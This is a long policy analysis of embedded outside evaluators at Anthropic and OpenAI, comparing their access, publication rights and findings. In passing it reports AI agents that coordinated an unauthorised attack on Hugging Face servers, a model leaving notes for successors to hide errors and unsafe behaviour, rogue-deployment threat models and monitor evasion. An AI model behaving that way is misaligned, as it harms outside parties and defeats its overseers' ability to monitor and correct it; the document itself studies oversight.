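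The two ratios of watchers to workers are closer than he implies. JPMorgan had about 260,000 employees in 2012, and the OCC alone had about one examiner there for every 4,000 of them. Six evaluators for 30,000 agents is one for every 5,000. But the agents work around the clock, and METR's team also has to examine the models, the company's managers and its plans. The bank examiners could also rely on accounts that JPMorgan had to keep under common rules.

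Those rules are the larger difference. A nuclear inspector can compare a pump's pressure with the figure in the plant's licence, but AI evaluators have no agreed limit on concealed actions per million agent-hours and no agreed way to count them. Cotra thinks that controlling advanced AI is an open scientific problem and that the industry still lacks the shared understanding needed to set standards. Embedded evaluators may have to help create the standards that inspectors elsewhere already have. AI developers also change their models and safeguards far more often than a nuclear plant replaces its reactor lid.

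A guest evaluator with the right to publish may have one advantage over a bank examiner, because it can warn people while there is still time to act. American law keeps most bank examination findings confidential, so the public usually learns what examiners knew only after a bank fails. But a published warning doesn't stop a training run. Davis-Besse and JPMorgan show that inspectors with strong legal powers can still fail, and an evaluator without those powers can do even less if the company delays or withholds a record.

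Rotation would also have greater drawbacks in AI. If a new evaluator needs three months to learn a developer's systems, that takes up an eighth of a two-year posting but half of a six-month one. METR already struggles to hire enough researchers, so short postings could leave nobody on site who knows the systems well enough to notice that something is missing.

A second group that never works at the company could protect against capture without shortening the postings. Its members would read the same records and draw their own conclusions, with no friendships with the developer's staff to preserve. Cotra would extend this check to scientists in general by having evaluators publish as much of their evidence and methods as possible. Outsiders could then tell which evaluators were competent and which had become too friendly with the company.

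## The embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay proposing that AI companies bring outside evaluators into their labs. A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) described the company's commitment as "stronger independent, third-party assessment of our models and safety practices". OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same day to match it. He said he would give independent evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

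That phrase doesn't specify which employees Altman meant. A new engineer may see only one project, while the head of safety can see most of the company's work on risk. Six days later, the signatories of the AI Evaluator Forum letter were more precise. They want evaluators to have access to the same relevant systems, data, tools and physical spaces as the senior staff who carry out comparable risk assessments, and to talk to relevant employees one to one. They allow an exception only for sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties.

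Their retaliation clause protects evaluators who choose a reasonable method or reach findings or conclusions that the company considers unflattering. They also want evaluators to be able to reach the company's board promptly, without managers filtering their reports.

The letter sets no minimum length for an evaluator's stay. Later in September, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper from the AI governance research centre GovAI, recommended continuous assessments, with detailed reports at least every quarter. It named three areas to start with: monitoring of internal agents, the security controls and permissions that limit those agents, and model alignment.

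Evaluators had worked inside both companies before, but only briefly. A METR red-teamer spent three weeks at Anthropic. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, he was asked to imagine that he was an evil Claude and work out how to start a "rogue AI deployment" without getting caught. From July 21 to August 11, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's monitoring system. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the two could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. They had an escort on site and used OpenAI devices that "never left the premises".

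OpenAI gave the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack even less time. It first invited the three researchers on site for two days, then invited them back twice, for six days in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They therefore had at most 18 person-days on site to study an attack by hundreds of agents.

### Six METR researchers at Anthropic

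Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on October 15. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the six as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, UA.News reports. As described, the arrangement comes close to what the letter's signatories asked for, differing mainly in what Anthropic excludes.

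Reuters lists customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture as off limits. The letter allows only the first exclusion. Privileged information may include a lawyer's account of a serious incident, which could be the frankest one in the company. A model's architecture affects how much of its reasoning appears as readable text, and an evaluator needs to know that to judge whether monitors could catch the model planning something harmful. Anthropic could answer specific questions about the architecture without revealing the rest, but METR would then have to trust the answers. The architecture exclusion may be narrower in practice. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* mentions only "certain model architecture details", and describes them as something Anthropic can redact from METR's reports.

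METR already limits who on its staff can see an unreleased model's output. If it extended this rule to everything the six learn at Anthropic, it would have to keep them off its work at OpenAI. That would protect Anthropic but prevent METR's best-informed staff from comparing the two companies.

Anthropic's other evaluators have much less access. The company is developing a system of three tiers:

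- First-tier evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- Second-tier evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval, apart from redactions.
- Third-tier evaluators, such as METR, have employee-like access and similar publication rights to the second tier.

SecureBio, which is in the first tier, published a pilot review of Anthropic's previous risk report and is now reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August report. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish once the review is complete. This is a sensible way to build trust, but Anthropic will read SecureBio's findings before deciding whether to promote it, which gives a reviewer that wants the promotion a reason to soften its criticism. Anthropic could remove most of that incentive by setting the conditions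 for promotion in advance and basing them on things like security and technical quality.

Accenture's work, done through its AI business Faculty, is to cover model evaluations, red-teaming and assessments of whether models behave as intended. Anthropic was also in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. The same post lists independence among the qualities an evaluator needs, and says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture has a joint business with Anthropic, which is hard to reconcile with the rule against financial or operational dependence.

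Security specialists quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* had mixed views of the METR arrangement. John Strand, who owns Black Hills Information Security, called it exactly the type of oversight people had been asking for and hoped it would become standard. Jacob Krell doubted that six people could keep up with a frontier laboratory and proposed watching whether Anthropic adds evaluators as its models become more capable. This is a useful test because outsiders can check it without seeing anything confidential.

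### Four assessors at OpenAI

On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The company promised them "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. These include checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with staff. Each assessor's access depends on the question it is there to answer, so the four have quite different terms.

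Apollo's pilot is the largest of those whose size is known. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. That is 24 person-months, nearly 30 times what the Hugging Face investigators could have spent on site. The team will look for attempts by models to subvert the controls on themselves or on their successors. One reason to look is that, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol began during training to leave instructions advising future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from the user.

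To test its four claims about subversion, Apollo will see relevant code and datasets, training run results with the model's rewards and any available reasoning, and records of behaviour that monitors flagged. It can also send its own prompts to intermediate checkpoints. This is much more access than an evaluator gets in a test before release. For example, Apollo could use the rewards and checkpoints to find a task that rewarded concealment and check whether the model concealed more afterwards.

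But Apollo's access covers only the agreed claims, specified models and set periods. OpenAI can withhold material if providing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold material merely because it is unfavourable. That promise will be hard to check, since Apollo may have no way of knowing whether a file withheld on security grounds was also unfavourable. Apollo can still explain publicly how the limits affected its work.

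OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo can talk to, although Apollo can suggest names. NPR reports that if an employee who is not on the list approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they have a substantive conversation. Such an employee therefore can't raise a concern with Apollo without the company knowing.

METR's work at OpenAI is narrower than its work at Anthropic. It will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. According to the terms quoted by thezvi, METR can sample checkpoints, the model's attempts at tasks and the monitoring records, and it sets its own priorities within that run. A second, broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring awaits agreement on its scope. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the alignment work is "less expansive" than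 METR had proposed. Even if METR is thorough, it could therefore miss misbehaviour that arose in other training runs.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, dated three days before OpenAI's announcement, is the fullest public account of any of the four agreements. Transluce will spend six weeks on site from early December, examining how well OpenAI's tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what the task intended. It will have access to a handful of models, including at least one internal-only model, with raw chains of thought. It can also read a large number of old transcripts, some of OpenAI's alignment tests and the documents in which the company argues that its models are safe. Transluce can use some of its own tests and tools, so it does not depend entirely on OpenAI's.

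OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. It pays for computing and equipment but not for the assessment. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, which gives OpenAI a reason to refuse less often.

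Transluce must take a disagreement first to its contact at OpenAI. It can then escalate to executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If that doesn't resolve the matter, it can approach the committee directly. This gives Transluce a route to the board, as the letter's signatories wanted, but the route may be slow. The pilot lasts six weeks, including the year-end holidays, so a two-week dispute over a set of transcripts would take up a third of it.

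Goodfire's role looks more like technical help than outside scrutiny. Its researchers will use tools that analyse a model's internal activity to monitor training runs, find the causes of undesired behaviour and improve alignment. The work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will also publish what it learns. thezvi compared the arrangement to contract work and noted a report by The Information that Goodfire had turned down OpenAI's offer to buy it for more than $5 billion. Goodfire's work may make OpenAI's models safer, but it is a weaker check on the company because Goodfire would be partly assessing models it had helped to correct.

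OpenAI's protocols also cover conflict disclosures and cool-off periods. A cool-off period usually means a wait before someone can work for an organization they oversaw, like the one for senior bank examiners. For AI evaluators, the wait would have to be long enough to discourage researchers from using a posting to get hired by the company, but not so long that few would accept the posting.

### The terms side by side

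| Evaluator and company | Main question | Team | Duration | Does the company approve the team? | Contact with employees | More access and disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | What risks do the company's models and practices pose? | 6 | Unknown | Unknown | Anthropic encourages staff to talk to them as colleagues | Unknown |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Is the chemical and biological chapter of the risk report sound? | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Anthropic will consider more access after the review |
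| Accenture at Anthropic | How do the models perform in tests, and do they behave as intended? | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Could models covertly subvert their developer, and would anyone notice? | 6 | 4 months | Unknown | Staff OpenAI selects; Apollo can suggest others | Unknown |
| METR at OpenAI | How did models misbehave in the largest training run? | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Scope of a second assessment still under discussion |
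| Transluce at OpenAI | How good are the company's own alignment tests? | Unknown | 6 weeks | Yes | Staff OpenAI approves | OpenAI decides on requests; Transluce can appeal to executives and a board committee |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What does models' internal activity show during training? | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Works with OpenAI's researchers | Unknown |

### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

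Transluce described the access in its own pilot as "not comparable" to employee-level or employee-like access. Its chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt, had signed the open letter two months earlier, so he presumably knew how far the terms fell short of it. Transluce may have decided that six weeks of limited access were better than none, particularly as OpenAI intends to follow them with a broader assessment in early 2027, which would last about eight weeks and also cover how test results influence decisions to release a model. The drawback of accepting poor terms is that OpenAI can announce embedded assessors while keeping most of its control over what they see.

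Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. None had access to OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. She likened this to being an "employee" who has no Slack and can discuss company information only with approved colleagues. She considers interviews important because employees can point out what an evaluator has missed.

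Who chooses the interviewees can affect whether evaluators learn of a serious problem. Suppose 200 employees work on subjects relevant to an assessment, five of them know about a serious problem, and the evaluators have time to interview 20. If the evaluators choose at random, they have about a 41% chance of interviewing at least one of the five. If the company chooses, the chance could be anywhere from zero to 100%, and the evaluators would not know what it was. Even an honest manager might lower it by accident, by proposing people who explain the system well instead of people who have seen it fail. If employees can approach the evaluators freely, one worried employee is enough to bring the problem to their attention.

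Mother Jones objected that OpenAI had the final say on much of the investigation and set different terms for each assessor. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI for copyright violations, as the article discloses, but the assessors' own accounts also describe the terms it criticised. The objection to different terms is weaker than the one to OpenAI's control, because a team that studies training rewards needs different files from one that reviews tests. The letter's signatories also asked for several organisations with different expertise.

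thezvi pointed out a larger gap in the choice of questions. None of the four assessors has the task of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. All four could do excellent work on the models without finding out whether managers had ignored a warning before a release. In GovAI's terms, the agreements cover alignment and, once METR and OpenAI settle the scope, monitoring, but the permissions that OpenAI gives its agents are not the main subject of any of them. The same newsletter praised OpenAI's choice of partners and welcomed the pilots, which nobody had forced on the company. It quoted Nathan Calvin, another critic, who found METR's scope extremely narrow but thought the collaborations reasonable as a first step.

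OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to deepen these relationships and share what it learns. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models our researchers use".

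OpenAI is right that the industry lacks a standard. The open letter is not binding, and its signatories did not work out details such as how to handle an informal remark from an employee. Starting with limited access also lets a company find security problems before they cause serious harm. But the lack of a standard doesn't explain why the terms are narrower than Altman promised in September. A month earlier, Anthropic had given METR access close to that of its risk staff, also without an industry standard. The pilots therefore do not fulfil Altman's promise, though later ones could. The follow-up with Transluce will be an early test, since OpenAI has already stated what it should add.

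EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on December 4 that OpenAI had narrowed Apollo's pilot, and that Nightingale's researchers thought the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding. It is unclear whether OpenAI had reduced Apollo's access since November, because Apollo had described it as "scoped" from the start. The worry is reasonable either way. For instance, Apollo's claim that models have not attempted subversion during internal use covers far more activity than that of selected models over a set period.

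### The dismissal of three safety researchers

OpenAI dismissed three of its safety researchers in October, between Altman's promise and the first agreements. All three had been closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face attack, according to thezvi. The stated reason was that they had shared information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration.

The three researchers later criticised the November agreements, arguing that the structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants to and that the company was retreating from Altman's commitment. One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that in the week he left he saw outside auditors negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements to their access. He asked colleagues why these talks were happening when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and wrote that "nobody had a good answer."

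Both accounts could be true. A company can legitimately dismiss someone who passes confidential information to outsiders, even if the motive is safety, and Balesni's description of the negotiations doesn't address whether he or the others broke a rule. People who have lost their jobs may also judge their former employer harshly. But Balesni's account of difficult negotiations fits the terms that OpenAI announced a few weeks later.

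The dismissals could make embedded evaluation harder, regardless of who is right. Employees who remain at OpenAI know that three colleagues lost their jobs over an outside collaboration on safety, and may decide to tell evaluators as little as possible. The open letter's clause on retaliation would not help them because it protects only evaluators. Developers could close this gap by stating in writing what staff may discuss and promising not to punish anyone for answering an evaluator's questions within those limits. Anthropic has encouraged staff to treat METR's researchers as colleagues, which helps, but an employee with bad news would probably want the promise as well.

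### Google, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind and Meta had shown METR some of their internal evidence before the September promises. In early 2026, they joined OpenAI and Anthropic in METR's risk study, which also drew on non-public information about how the companies used and monitored AI. METR designed the study to be repeatable at intervals, whether or not a company was releasing a model. xAI did not take part.

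When a company shares evidence for a study, it decides what to send, whereas an embedded evaluator works inside the company and can notice things that nobody thought to mention. In September, several chief executives supported embedding evaluators. The AI Evaluator Forum letter cites posts by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft, alongside those of Amodei and Altman, as calls to embed third-party organisations.

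Google, Meta and xAI also signed the White House accord, in which companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. A developer could keep that pledge by inviting an auditor for a week, without giving anyone a permanent place or a login. To match even OpenAI's pilots, each of the three would need to name its evaluators, say how long they will stay and let them publish the terms of their access.

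## What evaluators with inside access have found and been allowed to publish

An evaluator working inside a developer needs the company's permission to see the evidence, and under most agreements so far the company also has some control over what the evaluator publishes. METR usually describes these terms alongside its findings, so its 2026 reports show what inside access can reveal and how much of that reaches the public.

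### From a draft to a public report

OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text of METR's June 2026 post on GPT-5.6 Sol, which gave OpenAI more control over it than developers had over METR's other reports that year. METR explained in a footnote that both sides informally understood the review as a check for confidential information that would leave conclusions about risk alone. METR says it changed neither its conclusions nor its tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the post as robust oversight. The informal understanding would also have been less reliable if METR had found a reason to delay the release, because OpenAI would then have had much more to gain from using its legal right.

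METR had already negotiated better terms for its *Frontier Risk Report*, which it began in February. It gave the four participating companies a draft a week before publication. They could remove or anonymise non-public information about themselves, but METR did not need their approval to publish. OpenAI was one of the four, but it still required approval of the Sol post a few months later, so the concession evidently didn't carry over.

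| Work by METR | The developer's power over the text | What METR told readers about removals |
|---|---|---|
| *Frontier Risk Report*, February to March | Each company could remove or anonymise its own non-public information | Nothing important to the conclusions was missing, except where noted |
| GPT-5.6 Sol post, June | OpenAI had to approve the post | METR made no changes that it considered problematic |
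| Hugging Face inquiry, August | OpenAI could redact information | Nothing important to the conclusions was missing, except where noted |
| Assessment of research at Anthropic, November | Anthropic could redact any non-public information | Most of the most informative evidence was missing |

The last column depends on the evaluator's right to describe what a company removed. METR now puts a short redaction statement at the top of such reports, and readers can learn a lot from it without seeing secrets. Its weakness is that METR decides which removals are important enough to mention. In the *Frontier Risk Report*, companies removed several details that supported METR's key claims, but METR left these out of the statement because it did not think them important enough.

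The agreements that followed in October and November mostly kept the companies' right to redact but dropped their right to approve publication, except for evaluators in Anthropic's first tier. Transluce may list OpenAI's refusals, including files Transluce never saw, which a redaction statement would not cover.

Findings from interviews need a different safeguard. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes METR as saying it was "told" that AI speeds up Anthropic's research mainly by assisting people. Readers can't tell how many employees said this or whether the company stands behind it. An attestation, in which a senior employee confirms a fact in writing, would make the company answerable for it. The evaluator should ask for this confirmation without revealing who mentioned the fact, because employees will say less if their managers can trace their remarks.

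A company can also weaken a report by delaying it. The week's notice for the *Frontier Risk Report* avoided this, since METR could publish without a reply. A deadline for redactions would have a similar effect. Even heavy redaction doesn't have to take months. METR's report on its work at Anthropic came out on November 5, a week after the work ended on October 29.

The company's board could receive the full text even when the public gets a shorter one. Directors can already ask to see the company's secrets, so the need to protect them from competitors is no reason to withhold them from the board. Transluce can take a dispute to a board committee at OpenAI, but routinely sending the board the full text would inform directors even when there was no dispute. Anthropic has a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, that helps choose its directors. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*,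 the trust had the authority to request an outside review of the company's August risk report but had not used it.

### One report on four developers

METR's *Frontier Risk Report* covered agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally between February 16 and March 16, 2026. METR tested the companies' models and studied their internal evidence. It then wrote a private report for each company, asked what METR could disclose, and wrote the public report.

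METR assessed whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It divided the evidence into means (what harm the agents could do), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether the safeguards would stop them). It concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one hard to shut down. It expected this limit to weaken substantially within months, and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

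Until a company approved the use of its non-public information, it could leave the project without readers ever knowing that it took part. Companies that expected embarrassing results would have had the most reason to leave, so the findings about the four that stayed are a less reliable guide to the industry, though no less reliable about those four.

METR also described how its dependence on access affected the report. Because it needs good working relationships with developers, it offered the silent exit and objected only to the redactions it considered most serious. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR stands by its conclusions, and leaving out a poorly supported claim is often good practice. But comparisons would have helped people decide which companies to trust, and METR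 avoided them partly to protect its relationships. This is direct evidence that the need for future access can influence what an evaluator publishes, even when no company asks for a change.

### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has also reviewed risk reports that Anthropic wrote about its own models. For its October 2025 review, METR saw drafts with and without redactions and could comment on the redactions. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed two versions, dated February 11 and March 3, of a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. It published a separate review of each version and explained the differences between them. This practice is useful because a company could otherwise fix a fault during the review without anyone else learning about it.

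METR did the same in May for the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. Besides its objections to the survey, METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR also thought the argument overlooked the important possibility that AI could substantially accelerate AI research before it could do all of it. Six months later METR concluded that something like this was happening at Anthropic.

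If METR had relied only on the evidence in the report, it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that had emerged since the release of Opus 4.6, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. Anthropic was probably right about the model, but it had not shown this in its report. If the later evidence had been alarming, customers would already have been using the model.

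The May review was also narrower than the October 2025 review. Anthropic had relied heavily on non-public evidence, such as internal tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration, and METR had seen some of it during other projects. But METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* states that METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave this evidence out of the public report.

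### Six days inside OpenAI

The Hugging Face inquiry took place after the incident. The Decoder reports that OpenAI took at least a week after the agents' first problematic behaviour to realise that its own models had attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI then announced that METR would assess the models' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work on OpenAI's premises by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research. Their investigation covered events from June 26 to July 13. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR took no payment from OpenAI for the work.

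In its own analysis, Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. If the three investigators had each spent eight hours a day only on reviewing these actions, they would have had about 30 seconds for each one and no time for the agents' reasoning or their messages to each other. The investigators therefore relied on AI analysts, even though they found that the analysts missed details and were overconfident. Their conclusions about the broad pattern are more reliable than any claim that depends on a single rare message.

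The investigators concluded that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, coordinating it on an unauthorised message board. The Decoder described the goal as stealing test solutions, but the investigators thought the agents were mainly trying to work out how the test's scoring software worked. Hugging Face could see what the agents did on its own servers, but examining the reasoning behind those actions required OpenAI's records. The difference in motive matters for prevention, because better protection of the answers would stop an agent from stealing them but might not stop one that breaks into other systems to learn about the scoring software.

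The inquiry's report came out on August 26, the same day as OpenAI's own account. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the outside report was 91 pages long and OpenAI's was 37. Readers could therefore compare the two before the company's version became the accepted one.

### How fast Anthropic's research is accelerating

METR's largest study inside a single company took 11 weeks, from August 12 to October 29, 2026. METR investigated whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than before and, if so, how much of the speedup was due to AI. It had data on test scores, training methods, computing power, staff numbers and the code that employees and agents produced. It also interviewed about 15 key employees on agreed subjects that excluded the most sensitive ones.

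This was deep access, but not the employee-level access that six METR researchers received in October. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models. Two Anthropic researchers collected and analysed data and met METR's team often. METR believed they knew more than anyone else at Anthropic about measuring the acceleration. Their help probably prevented many misunderstandings, but it also meant that the company being assessed taught METR how to interpret much of the evidence.

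The main public evidence of faster progress is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen at an estimated 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as saying that the past year brought as much progress on benchmarks as the two years before October 2025.

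The figure depends on which models the analysis includes. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7, and METR got a higher number because it added newer models that Anthropic had not released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Three of these, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Adding other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4, and it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed.

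| Estimate | Growth compared with the earlier rate | Months of earlier progress made in one year |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest result among METR's analyses | 1.1 | 13 |
| With models from other developers | 1.4 | 17 |
| Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 | 20 |
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 | 23 |
| Highest result among METR's analyses | 2.9 | 35 |

The lowest figure is well below the 95% interval, which suggests that the interval does not capture all the uncertainty about how to do the analysis. Growth of 1.1 times the old rate would be hard to distinguish from no change. The benchmark results therefore make acceleration likely but do not establish its size. Drawing also on the evidence that Anthropic redacted, METR judges that progress on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled in speed, but it would not be surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 times or 3 times.

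The estimate may be too high, because the index mostly measures tasks with answers that are easy to check and because Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If a normal rate would have been 20% higher than the one METR used, the acceleration would fall from 1.9 to about 1.6. But METR also saw signs that some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and the index has sometimes understated the growth in models' practical effects. There is no agreement on how large any of these corrections should be.

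METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. An outsider could measure a model's scores but would struggle to rule this out, because developers rarely publish detailed records of their computing power. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. If 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9 came from AI, the rate without AI's contribution would be about 1.2, so AI would have made the current work about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be. The full effect of AI would be somewhat larger, since employees were already using AI before October 2025.

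Anthropic's staff reported much bigger effects. In informal polls, users of its most capable internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double the figure from a few months earlier. METR considered the polls very weak evidence. People answered them quickly, and a faster employee doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. Suppose AI makes a share s of a project k times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged. The whole project then becomes faster by a factor of

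1 / ((1 − s) + s / k)

If AI makes half of a project 12 times as fast, but the other half consists of waiting for experiments to finish, the whole project becomes only 1.8 times as fast. With a sixfold speedup of the first half, the whole project becomes 1.7 times as fast. So even if the poll answers were accurate, doubling personal productivity might barely change the company's pace.

*Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German version of METR's text, reports that most of METR's team had come to believe in an approximate doubling, but substantial disagreement remained. Researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine the evidence, much of which had several plausible interpretations. Publishing each researcher's estimate would show how much they disagreed without revealing any of Anthropic's secrets.

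thezvi reports that before the study, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. People who change their minds can still be wrong, but a result that contradicts the evaluators' expectations is unlikely to be just a product of them.

METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but it was not confident in this assessment because its view had changed several times as it received more detailed information. thezvi writes that a naive extrapolation would put full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors without human help, less than a year away. Whether that extrapolation is reasonable depends largely on the bottlenecks, and Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of them.

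### Two versions of the August risk report

METR published a second document on November 5, a review of the automated research section of Anthropic's August risk report. KSL reports that METR compared the public report with a private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public version understated the acceleration at the time.

According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic said in the public report that AI made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe AI had made it twice as fast. It had lowered its confidence in this judgement because its most concrete tests were starting to saturate.

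Anthropic's statement does not, on its face, contradict METR's figures. Anthropic was comparing its research with what it would be without AI, whereas METR's 1.9 compares progress now with progress before October 2025. METR's estimate of AI's contribution implies a speed-up of about 1.6 times since then, and the total could still be below two after adding the help AI already provided before that date. The August report also covered the company only up to July 15, before most of METR's work. However, the statement could be literally correct and still give too low an impression of the speed-up, and METR's criticism concerned the report as a whole.

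The gap could have arisen in two ways. If the private version described faster progress than the public one, Anthropic's redactions or wording misled readers. If the other internal data showed faster progress than either version, the company's analysis was out of date. An evaluator who reads only the private version can catch a misleading redaction, but needs the underlying data to catch an outdated analysis.

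Some evidence counts against deliberate concealment. By September, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, and the Haiku 5.5 card later raised the figure to 1.7. Anthropic was therefore publishing estimates close to METR's before METR's report appeared. But readers of the August report did not have those figures, and METR's correction came about 12 weeks after it. At 1.9 times the old pace, 12 weeks brings as much progress as more than five months did before. Reviews have to come out faster as development speeds up, or they will be out of date when they appear.

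### Whether Anthropic was right to redact the evidence

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, but it had no right to change METR's overall conclusions about risk. METR could state whether those conclusions depended on redacted material, and it published a table showing which key evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

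Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement printed by ETV Bharat. He said that explaining exactly what was driving the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and could provide "a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the risks that worried METR. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and said the company was still weighing the pros and cons.

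The safety argument for redaction is convincing for technical details. If one training method accounts for much of the acceleration, publishing it could help every competitor speed up, and even naming the most important input might show a rival where to spend its money. But the commercial argument applies to almost any internal figure, because such figures could help competitors or affect investors, and Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. Outsiders can't tell how many of the redactions each argument would justify.

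Neither argument is a reason for METR to be the only outside group that reads the full text. A second evaluator could read it under the same confidentiality rules and publish a short statement on whether the evidence supports the conclusions. The statement would reveal no methods, and readers would no longer have to trust a single team. A government evaluator could do the same. Kelsey Piper has suggested that Congress should subpoena Anthropic, and thezvi backs the suggestion.

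The redactions also distort the public debate, although they left METR's conclusions intact. Readers mainly see the benchmark index, which has known weaknesses, and not the evidence METR found more persuasive. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal. That is a lot to ask when one of the evaluators was in job talks with Anthropic, even though the findings were unwelcome to the company.

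On balance, Anthropic had a good reason to withhold methods from the public, but not to let only one outside party read the full evidence. The assessment is still much more valuable than none, because without it the public would have had only Anthropic's own estimates and no independent judgement of whether they were too low.

### What inside access added, and what developers changed

Outside testers would eventually have learned of some of these findings, and for those the main advantage of inside access is an earlier warning. thezvi notes that someone looking only at released models can still argue that there was one jump, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. Anyone could test that argument once Anthropic releases its newer models, but by then the company would probably have moved on to their successors.

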